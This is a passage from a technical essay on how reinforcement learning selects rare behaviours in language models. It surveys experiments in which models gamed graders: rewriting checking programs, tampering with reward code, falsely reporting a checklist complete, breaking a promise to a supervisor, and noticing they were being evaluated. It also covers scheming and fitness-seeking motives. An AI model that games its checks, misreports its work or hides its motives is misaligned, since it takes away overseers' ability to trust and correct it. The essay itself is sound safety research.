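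With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the starting models often ran out of tokens before finishing, and finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this gain didn't come from new knowledge. On problems where a trained model had gained by finishing more often within 4,000 tokens, it scored 68%, while the starting models scored 44% at the same limit. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%.

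Sixteen of the 20 models had trained under limits that their starting models rarely hit. Their physics scores rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points through reliability and 0.2 through finishing. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets.

The reliability gain is a case of transfer, since all 20 models had trained on competition mathematics and nearly all of them on little or no physics. Better use of existing knowledge seems to be what transferred. Yang had a language model compare right and wrong solutions and identify the step that made the difference. In 26 cases where such a step decided the outcome, the starting model had written that step in at least one of its other attempts. In 17 of the 26, even its wrong attempts stated the step but didn't follow it through.

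Yang's own training run, on the eight-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, separates general habits from problem content more clearly. The model trained on physics for up to 60 updates with a limit of 12,000 tokens. Its score on new problems rose from 16% to 26% because it finished more of its answers. Accuracy among finished answers stayed flat, while the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution fell by half. An unfinished answer earns no reward on any problem, so any problem that the model finishes on only some attempts can teach it to finish in time.

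Knowledge about particular problems did not spread to other problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve its results on the other 293 hard problems or the held-out test. Yang also tried five ways of supplying the physical setup of a problem, such as a hint in the prompt or a teacher's full solution. Hints raised the fraction of correct statements about the setup during training from 55% to 92%, yet the score on new problems stayed within about a point of the score from plain reinforcement learning. None of the four methods Yang could evaluate beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The fifth method rewarded the model for describing the setup, and the model learned to game the scorer.

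A more sensitive test paired each hard training problem with a twin, a much easier question that used the same physics. Twins of problems that had earned reward improved by 9.6 points more than other twins, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 18.2. The difference disappeared on twins that the model finished both before and after training, which again suggests that the gain came from finishing more answers, though Yang chose that comparison after first looking at the data. The run was also short, with only one or two repetitions per method. Longer training evidently spreads more than the habit of finishing on time, since the released models became more reliable on physics after training on mathematics.

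### How a useless habit rides along

Suppose a rare method passes 90% of the time and all other attempts pass 30% of the time, so w is 3. A habit of reasoning has no effect on passing, but it occurs in 60% of the attempts that use the method and in 10% of the rest. Each percentage point the method gains then raises the habit's share by half a point.

| Rounds | Share using the method | Share showing the habit | Habit's apparent relative pass rate |
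|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 1.83 |
| 7 | 69% | 44% | 1.44 |
| 10 | 98% | 59% | 1.02 |

The habit rises from 10% of attempts to about 44% after seven rounds, and it will level off at 60%. Among attempts that use the method, those with the habit pass no more often than those without it. Across all attempts, however, those with the habit pass almost twice as often in the middle of the run, so comparing the overall pass rates would wrongly suggest that the habit helps. An observer may not know which method to hold fixed, so adding the habit to some attempts or removing it from others would be an even better test.

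Expert iteration encourages hitchhiking because each refit trains the model on all of a kept attempt, including the parts that didn't help it succeed. GRPO has the same weakness when its reward depends only on the final answer, since every token in an attempt then gets the same advantage.

How far the habit spreads depends on whether the refit preserves its pairing with the method. In genetics, the mixing of gene variants breaks up combinations that selection has favored. Similarly, if a refit matched the overall frequencies of the method and the habit but made the two independent, the habit would gain a tenth of a percentage point in the first round and nothing afterward.

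Shared weights can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the method works on only half of the problems. With faithful copying, the habit would end up in 60% of attempts on those problems and 10% on the others, or 35% overall. If training on the first half also makes the habit more common on the second half, its overall share can approach 60%.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models reason about how a task will be scored, and all of these mechanisms could make that habit more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the habit during part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, such as guessing what hidden tests might check.

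Metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. One narrow form, in which the model remarks that it may be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts on alignment tests. Training included no such tests, so the habit seems to have transferred from the environments that were included. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

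Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the same stretch of training, so the habit probably didn't spread by helping the model cheat. Guessing what a grader will check could also help an honest attempt pass, by drawing attention to requirements that the task leaves unstated. Or the habit could have spread because it occurred alongside careful checking in general, which helped attempts pass. The habit did depend on context. In two tests that differed only in whether a high or a low score would keep the model from deployment, remarks about evaluation became much more common only in the version that penalized high scores. Finding out whether the habit itself helped would require comparing pass rates for attempts with and without it that are otherwise alike.

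The behavioral selection model, developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies the idea of selection to an AI model's motives. It treats the AI's decisions as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect its behavior. A pattern gains influence when the actions it favors lead training to strengthen it. A motive, in this sense, is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will bring about a certain outcome. To estimate how strongly training favors a motive, one checks whether pursuing that outcome would earn reward.

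Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motive that would do about equally well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers aim for influence over how the deployed model behaves, or for something that directly leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim for something that such influence would make possible later, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are collections of narrow aims, such as passing particular kinds of tests, that together produce the same behavior.

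Since all three produce nearly the same behavior in training, something other than reward must determine which one develops. Breadth may be a factor, because a single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a narrow one. This would favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, from its distant goal to the need for reward now. Training never requires that step, so it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research presents these as considerations and regards it as far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

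### How varied training could favor a rarer habit

*Fitness-Seekers* makes the argument from breadth in words, and a 2026 post, *Physics of RL*, turns it into a mathematical toy model. Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. If p is the share that does, the expected reward in one training environment is

p × R + (1 − p) × L

where R is the average reward of attempts with such reasoning (the reward-seeking skill) and L is the average reward of the others (the local skill). The difference R − L is the skill gap. While it is positive, training increases p, and while it is negative, training reduces p.

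Unlike the pass rates in the odds rule, both skills improve with practice, and each improves faster when more attempts use it. The post calls this speed of improvement learnability. A habit that starts out rare is at a serious disadvantage because nearly every attempt trains the local skill. Both skills also have the same ceiling, so the gap between them can close before the habit has spread.

In the previous section's small-step example, with pass rates of 90% and 30%, a habit that started at 0.1% of attempts needed about 8,400 steps to become the majority. Suppose the local skill catches up after 80 steps. In a single environment, that is only about 1% of the steps the habit needs. Now suppose there are about 105 environments, and the habit transfers fully among them while local skills don't transfer at all. Each step then does as much for the habit as 105 steps did in a single environment,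 so 80 steps are enough. A habit that starts at 0.01% needs about ten times as many environments, and one that starts at 1% needs only about 11.

*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of tradeoff in its simulations. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs to prevail, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This still held when environments varied in their starting skills and in their similarity to one another, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills did. The absolute numbers of environments mean little because the post rescaled the distances between environments to keep the simulations manageable.

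Full refits remove the disadvantage of being rare, so the habit wouldn't need other environments to overcome it. It would then matter how much the local skill improves in the rounds before the habit takes over. More varied problems would still help the habit get started by giving it more chances to appear in the first sample.

### Objections to the argument from breadth

Reasoning about reward uses tokens, which the toy model doesn't account for. Under a tight token limit, this could do more harm than good. If such reasoning raised the accuracy of finished attempts from 30% to 33% but lowered the finishing rate from 90% to 80%, the pass rate would fall from 27% to 26.4%, and the habit would slowly decline. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that efficiency can work for or against reward-seeking. If reward-seeking only adds to the local skills, a model does better to improve those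 skills and skip the extra reasoning. But if one general skill can replace many local ones, it may be more efficient.

Local skills may also catch up early, as in the single-environment case. They can overtake the reward-seeking skill, because a rare habit gets little practice. The skill gap is then negative, and training makes the habit rarer. The post also assumes that better local skills don't help attempts that involve reward-seeking, but it describes the opposite assumption as somewhat more realistic, since a model that reasons about reward can still use what it knows about the task. Under that assumption, the gap would close more slowly.

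A more basic objection is that reward can shape a model's behavior without the model representing reward. In the extreme case, a network could memorize a good action for every training situation. Yang's model didn't have to think about its grader to learn to finish on time. The usual reply is that memorized actions and narrow habits fail in unfamiliar situations, where a model that can work out what the grader rewards still does well. That gives reward-seeking an advantage in varied training, but it doesn't show that real training produces it.

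Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it directly in checkpoints from o3's training, again without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

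| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Memorizing good actions would not by itself explain why the model responded to the documents this way. Højmark and colleagues also ran tests with neutral features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early one did, while its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The increase was small or uncertain on some tests. The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader influenced the model more as training went on, but not whether direct benefit, transfer or hitchhiking was responsible.

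Nobody has yet checked the toy model's main assumptions, which are that transfer from different environments adds up linearly, that attempts fall into two kinds, and that a single number per environment can represent the tendency to seek reward. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers set the skill gap, measure how much each skill transfers, and test whether a rarer habit needs more environments.

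### Motives that pass equally often

If two motives lead to the same outputs, the covariance in the Price equation is zero for both, and the filter won't favor either one, however many rounds are run. Which one spreads depends on how common each was at the start, what each happens to occur with, how well each transfers, luck in sampling, and the training update. In Geodesic's toy model, the update favors whichever motive is already more common.

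Such ties can occur in ordinary cases. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks reward behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In a subtler example from Redwood Research, one model seeks reward over a whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, while another seeks only the rewards that follow its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, the two aims coincide at every step.

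Flaws in the grader break the tie, but they often give a reward-seeker only a small advantage. Suppose the intended behavior fails on 2% of problems because of faulty tests, and a reward-seeker passes every problem. The reward-seeker's w is then about 1.02. If it starts at one attempt in a thousand, it would need about 340 rounds with full refits to reach a majority, so over any realistic number of rounds the starting shares would matter far more than the flaws.

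Developers need situations in which two such motives lead to different actions to tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues create one with invented documents. Redwood Research suggests another, the honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward should set its reward to the maximum if it believes the offer. But training against the results would make the test another filter, and the motives that survived would include any that lead a model to hide them. Redwood Research's example is a model that gives up reward now to stay in use.

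## Experiments in which an uncommon behavior became common

A direct test of the odds rule would start with a behavior measured at one attempt in a thousand, run several rounds of expert iteration with full refits, and record the behavior's share after each round. Published experiments only approximate this test. Some used expert iteration but ran only one round per task or followed behaviors that were already common. Others started from a measured rate near one in a thousand but trained with policy gradients, which slow the spread of rare behaviors. In several, researchers raised the starting share before the main training began, and some starting shares are reported only as "near zero".

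Most of these experiments concern reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers can build a task with a known loophole and count how often a model uses it.

### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

An early experiment in 2024 ran 15 rounds of best-of-5 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each round trained the model on 100 of its own answers from each of four datasets, and each answer was the highest-scoring of five to the same question. The scores favored bad behavior, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. On four datasets the model never trained on, reward hacking became 2.6 times as common on average, with increases of 1 to 19 percentage points.

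Under the ideal best-of-5 curve, a behavior that always wins goes from 0.1% to 96% in five rounds. Hacking on the four test datasets grew by a factor of only 2.6 in 15 rounds, or less than 7% per round, mainly because the filter never acted on those datasets and hacking there could grow only by transfer. Even on the training datasets, the ideal curve probably didn't apply. The questions were multiple-choice, so several of the five answers would often have tied for the best score, leaving the filter no basis for choosing among them. Each refit also used only 400 examples and may have stopped well short of matching them.

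After training, the model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. This reasoning didn't directly affect the scores, so selection could favor it only through the answers it led to.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured rates low enough to compare with the one-in-a-thousand case. They repeated an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who had trained models on a series of increasingly serious kinds of cheating and found that some went on to tamper with their own reward. The replication used GPT-4o mini and five tasks:

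- agreeing with a user's philosophical views
- overrating a user's bad poems
- falsely reporting that a safety checklist is complete, when a note in the file warns that the user will check
- the same false report without the note
- editing the code that computes the model's own reward, a task used only for testing

Each training task had one round of expert iteration. The model made attempts, the filter kept those that cheated successfully, and fine-tuning on them produced the model for the next task. The run stopped if fewer than ten attempts passed the filter. The table gives the share of the 1,024 attempts at each stage that cheated.

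| Task tested | Latest training task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | none | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Poems | philosophy | 1.27% | 0.78% | 2.93% |
| Checklist with note | poems | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Checklist without note | poems | 0% | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| Checklist without note | checklist with note | run stopped | run stopped | 84.66% |

The largest jump came in the last step of run 3, when a single round of training on 19 successful attempts raised cheating on the other checklist from about 1% to 85%, multiplying its odds about 500-fold. This is the extreme case of the odds rule, in which only attempts with the behavior can pass the filter. The two checklist tasks are nearly identical, so the cheating transferred almost completely. The original model never cheated on the second one in 10,240 attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that in more realistic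 training, cheating would probably make up only a small part of the kept attempts, and w would then be far smaller.

Luck in sampling also mattered. At a rate of 0.2%, collecting 19 successes takes roughly 9,500 attempts. The other two runs started this task at about 0.1%, or one success in 1,024 attempts. They produced fewer than ten successes and ended there, although the same advantage was available to them.

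No run of this standard method led to reward tampering. In a variant, the model could see its reward, reflect on how to improve, and try again up to five times before the filter chose what to keep. Two of three runs with this variant produced a few cases of tampering, even though the model could not reflect during the test. Reflection makes successes more common before the filter is applied. Without any training, reflection led GPT-4o mini to cheat on the second checklist in 2% of sequences of attempts.

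### Formats that compete in models trained from scratch

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, so they could tell where each style of answer came from. The datasets included TinyGSM, which gives solutions as Python functions; OpenMathInstruct1, which puts code between special tags; and OpenMathInstruct2, which uses ordinary prose. They then trained the models on grade-school word problems with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, and rewarded only correct answers.

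Nearly every run settled on one format. In a model with 150 million parameters, 62% of answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% the TinyGSM format. TinyGSM became dominant before PPO had gone through the problems once. Going from 28% to 95% requires a 49-fold increase in the odds, which takes six rounds of full refits at w = 2. The format that became dominant was usually the one with the highest accuracy at the start, as the odds rule predicts.

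Two exceptions are harder to explain. One model was trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data before PPO but started with a similar mix of formats. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, yet the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over and overall accuracy fell. The rich-get-richer effect of small steps could favor the more common format, but only if the two were almost equally accurate. In the softmax model, if the two formats have shares of 62% and 28% and the remaining 10% always fails, the more common format gains on the other only if its accuracy is within about 8% of the other's.

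The other exception was a model with a billion parameters. Its prose answers were the least common at the start and less accurate than its TinyGSM answers, but they became the most common. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in natural language. If the model's prose answers also improved faster during training, then the initial pass rates were a poor guide to w later on. A constant w can't produce either exception.

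Their expert-iteration runs changed the mix of formats much less than PPO did. In each of three rounds, the model made 64 attempts per problem, and the researchers then trained the original model again on only the distinct correct answers. The model trained on all three datasets answered almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format after PPO, but shifted only modestly toward it after expert iteration on a comparable number of examples. The researchers attribute the smaller shift to restarting from the original model each round.

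Restarting alone shouldn't have this effect with full refits, but these refits made only two passes over the data and may have ended before the model fully fit it. Removing duplicates could also have weakened selection. If TinyGSM's simple code led the model to write the same correct answer many times, only one copy stayed in the training set. There were also just three rounds, which at w = 1.5 would raise a format's share from 28% to only 57%.

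### Words that started near one in a thousand

The measurements closest to the one-in-a-thousand case come from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted model training. Its researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, write stories about an ancient forest. The reward secretly favored stories containing a certain word. Each word had its own 100-step run with a batch size of 128. At the start, five of the words each appeared in fewer than 10% of stories, while a sixth, "whisper", appeared in 84%.

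The table compares how long each word took to reach half of the stories with three predictions, all constructed to match "forgotten". Under equal growth, the odds rise by the same factor (1.25) in every step, however rare the word is, much as they do from round to round with full refits. Under proportional growth, a word spreads in small softmax steps, so its odds grow in proportion to its share while it is rare. Square-root growth lies between these two and occurs in GRPO with very large groups.

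| Word | Starting share | Steps to half of stories | Equal growth | Square-root growth | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

"Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still rising. Equal growth works well for "midnight" but is much too fast for the three rarest words, and proportional growth is much too slow for all of them. Square-root growth comes closest overall. At first, fewer than one in five batches of 128 stories would include "Tuesday", which could explain why it took even longer than the square-root estimate.

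These comparisons are rough. The starting shares are all multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that they come from 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one. If so, its true starting rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and it may not have been rarer than "copper" or "ocean". The words also differ in how easily they fit into a story about a forest.

The curves have the expected shape. In related runs that rewarded the word "silver", the share of answers containing it stayed near zero, climbed to about half in roughly 20 steps, and then leveled off as nearly every answer included it. The variation in the hidden reward peaked when the share was between 34% and 58%, as expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no trait with share p is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. Prime Intellect describes silver's starting share only as near zero, so these runs test the shape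 of the curve but not how the time to takeover depends on the word's initial rarity.

Other words became more common along with "Tuesday", a clear case of hitchhiking. "Iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. The reward didn't favor any of those words in that run. The researchers think a weekday fits an adventure story better than a fairy tale, so the model began writing a different kind of story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, and almost no other words spread with it.

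How fast "silver" spread depended on the rest of the reward, which scored how well an answer followed explicit writing instructions. The word reached half of the answers after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once and almost never could. It took 47 steps when the only instruction was so easy that the score was perfect from the start, and 77 steps when seven instructions left room for steady improvement. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the word and the instructions compete for a limited training signal, so if all attempts do equally well on the instructions, the hidden word accounts for most of the difference in their rewards.

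An instruction not to write about metals was meant to prevent the hack, but with it "silver" took over after 41 steps instead of 64. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made the word more likely, which would have raised its starting share. A model three times the size also hacked sooner with the instruction, at 53 steps instead of 66.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be a risk, but its experiments support this only down to a rate of about one in 640. Rare actions often failed to spread in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text game, but there is less to stop a planted word from spreading, because adding it to a story improves the reward whatever else the story contains.

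### Habits that researchers made more common first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started at a similar low level, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen improved sharply from around step 30, as its answers grew longer and included more checking and backtracking (abandoning an approach that wasn't working). Even before training, Qwen's answers included both behaviors more often than Llama's. Llama's answers included little of either throughout training.

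Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the habits caused the improvement. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained the habits and then repeated the PPO training. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but had wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples with empty or meaningless filler in place of reasoning left Llama at about 30% to 35% accuracy, so room for longer answers wasn't enough. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the habits also brought Llama to Qwen's level, while a similar amount of text without them did not.

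These results fit a selection model in which a habit has to be common enough to appear in successful attempts. They don't test the odds rule closely, because Gandhi and colleagues counted how many times each habit occurred per answer, and one answer could include several checks. Testing the rule would take the share of answers that contained each habit. The counts also missed some of the model's search, because late in training Qwen often stopped noting, for example, that a result was too high and just tried one combination after another. Explicit checking became less visible while the search continued.

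The results also show that a habit's advantage depends on which other habits are available. When Llama's examples included four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target. When only one of the two weakened habits accompanied backtracking, that habit persisted. It may have been more useful relative to the alternatives in that case, or it may have survived because it occurred alongside backtracking.

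*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same puzzle to study hacking. The model could edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the program that checked the solution. The reward depended only on whether the check passed. When the researchers trained eight models directly with GRPO, only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually hacked in about 60% of attempts.

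They then fine-tuned the six other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. These were filtered only by the flawed check, so about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were hacks. All six models still hacked at a rate near zero when GRPO began. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

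In a control run, the researchers removed those few examples of hacks from the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout the same GRPO training, and the model came to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The examples also influenced which hack spread. With them, the model almost always rewrote the checking program so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its hack without examples, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

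Khalifa and colleagues also varied the fraction of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Under the odds rule, raising it from 5% to 10% or 20% should make hacking take over sooner but not change its final rate. As expected, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% from all three starting points, though more slowly from 5%. But two Qwen models leveled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples were hacks, compared with 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were. The slower start may have given the models time to get better at solving problems honestly, which reduced the advantage of hacking before it had spread.

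The percentages in this experiment describe the fine-tuning examples. The odds rule needs the model's own hacking rate after fine-tuning, which could be quite different. The 1.2% case shows that a small share of hacking examples can make a hack spread when it otherwise didn't, but it isn't a measured rise in the model's hacking rate from 1.2% to 96%.

### Predicting when a hack takes over

A developer could predict a takeover from the original model alone if the starting share and relative pass rate were enough to determine it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested whether the starting share predicts a takeover, using 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could exploit a loophole by writing its own test function and passing it for full reward. The researchers recorded the step at which hacks first made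 up at least half of attempts.

A higher starting rate did not always bring this step earlier, and runs with the same starting model varied considerably. More attempts per problem made hacking take over sooner. In the text game, larger groups hindered a rare action, but the two results are compatible because the total number of attempts there was fixed. Here, going from 16 to 64 attempts per problem also quadrupled the number of attempts in each step, which gave rare hacks more chances to appear.

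The takeover also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest this happened because the hard problems came later, when hacks had already appeared and few honest attempts could compete with them. In the odds rule, w is higher on hard problems, so this order applies the strongest selection once the hack is no longer rare.

Their simulator resembles the softmax model with shared weights added. For each problem, it tracks the shares of attempts that are correct, that are hacks, and that are neither. In each simulated step, it samples attempts according to these shares and compares their rewards roughly as GRPO does. It then adjusts the shares on all problems, including those it didn't sample. They took the strength of these effects from real training runs.

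The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger one under eight training setups. Its estimate of the median takeover step was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median of five actual runs of the larger model from five others gave a larger average error, 23.5%. In one setup, both errors were zero, probably because no run reached the halfway mark before training ended. Without that setup, the simulator's average error rises to about 13%. A simulation of selection can therefore predict the timing fairly well once it includes transfer, sampling luck and the details of training, which the simple odds rule leaves out.

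A second loophole let the model earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Among attempts that did so without solving the problem, ordinary faulty programs were relatively common at first, but programs with the expected answers hard-coded were much rarer. The hard-coded programs eventually dominated. They pass the examples reliably, while faulty programs pass only by accident, and this difference in pass rates would explain the reversal.

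Hacking does not always become the dominant behavior. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier programming problems slowed hacking and lowered its final rate. The researchers extended those runs from 400 steps to 800 to check whether hacking was only delayed, and the rate hardly changed. A hack gains little on a problem the model can already solve, because honest attempts earn the same reward, so hacking would stop spreading once honest attempts became reliable.

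EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. Here too, hacking grew slowly: Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The Qwen models in the *SimHack* runs needed no such request, but a single trick worked on every problem there. A model facing 26 kinds of exploit benefits less from discovering each one, unless it learns to look for exploits in general.

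### The same curve without selection

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence of selection, because ordinary fine-tuning can produce one too. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on a fixed set of exploits, without selecting among the model's own attempts. At eight unevenly spaced checkpoints, the model used an exploit in 0.03%, 0.3%, 0.45%, 1.1%, 6.6%, 35%, 44% and 61% of attempts. The rate rose slowly at first and flattened later, as it would under selection.

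Judging by the model's reasoning, the early exploits appear to have been largely accidental. At the third checkpoint, the reasoning for 62.5% of successful exploits contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By the fifth, this had fallen to about 17%. The count of successful exploits therefore included both accidental and deliberate ones, and the deliberate share grew during training. The starting share of 0.03% covers exploits of any kind, so it is a poor measure of how often the model deliberately exploited loopholes at the start.

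## What happens to pass@k and diversity over repeated rounds

Repeated self-training can make a model much better on its first attempt but worse when it gets many attempts. Suppose a model solves two problems on 30% and 5% of attempts, and after several rounds it solves them on 90% and 0.1%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 0.175 to 0.45. But pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.53, because the model used to solve the second problem within 64 attempts 96% of the time and now does so only 6% of the time.

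| Attempts, k | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The trained model has a higher pass@k up to four attempts and a lower one from five on. At k = 64, its large gain on the easier problem makes no difference, because 64 attempts were already certain to solve it. Only problems with a low success rate still affect the result. The trained model can still solve the harder problem, but the last row shows that it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance, up from 14 before training.

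### How a model can lose a problem it used to solve

A correctness filter keeps only correct attempts, so if a model learned every problem separately, a full refit could only raise the success rate on problems with a kept attempt. The success rate on a problem can fall only because of what the model learns from other problems, or because later rounds of sampling produce no correct solution to it. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time, leaving no solution to that problem in the training set.

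Suppose method A solves 90% of the problems and method B solves the other 10%. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, so on every problem it initially uses A in 30% of attempts and B in 5%. The remaining 65% of attempts always fail. With full refits, the odds rule gives the following results.

| Rounds | Share using B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 27.5% | 99.6% |
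| 1 | 1.8% | 88.5% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

Nearly all of the gain in pass@1 comes in the first round, but most of the loss in pass@64 comes in later rounds. Method B always works where it applies, but A works nine times as often overall, so each round divides the odds of the model using B rather than A by nine. If the model could distinguish the two kinds of problem, it would learn to use B where B works, and pass@64 would not fall.

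### Measurements of pass@k over several rounds

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a mild version of this pattern in small models trained without an answer key. The models were three of Microsoft's Phi models and Llama-3.2-3B. The tasks included grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and competition problems from MATH. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers and graded them itself. Of the answers with a high enough grade, the filter kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

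During self-training, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%, and Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K training problems rose from 63% to 89%. Sun and colleagues compared pass@k at the start and after five and ten epochs. Pass@k rose with training for small k and fell slightly for large k.

This filter directly favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so some loss of variety is expected. The result is weaker evidence about filters that only check correctness. Self-grading also eventually made two of the Phi models more certain and less accurate at the same time on MATH, probably because they were learning from wrong answers that they rated highly.

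The study's theory describes the solver-verifier gap, which is how much better the selected answers are than ordinary ones, with quality measured by the model's own uncertainty. It assumes that the rate of learning is proportional to the gap. Under that assumption, the gap and the model's improvement both decay exponentially toward a limit. Exponential curves fit the measured uncertainty closely. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap closes because the answers become less varied, since the best of 16 similar answers is hardly better than a typical one. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem similarly ties each round's guaranteed gain to the variance among outputs.

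Qi, Baby and colleagues (June 2026) give figures for each round in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles where each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out which. The model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. It then learned by DPO to prefer solutions it had mostly judged correct over those it had mostly judged wrong. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. A second experiment used a general set of reasoning problems for training and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for testing.

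| Rounds | Puzzles, pass@1 | Puzzles, pass@32 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

On the puzzles, pass@1 rose by 13 points while pass@32 stayed within a point of its starting value. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model became more likely to give solutions it could already reach, and didn't learn to solve many new puzzles. It didn't noticeably lose the ability to solve any either, although pass@32 isn't very sensitive to such losses. If the success rate on a puzzle fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of solving it in 32 attempts would only fall from 99.9% to 96.6%.

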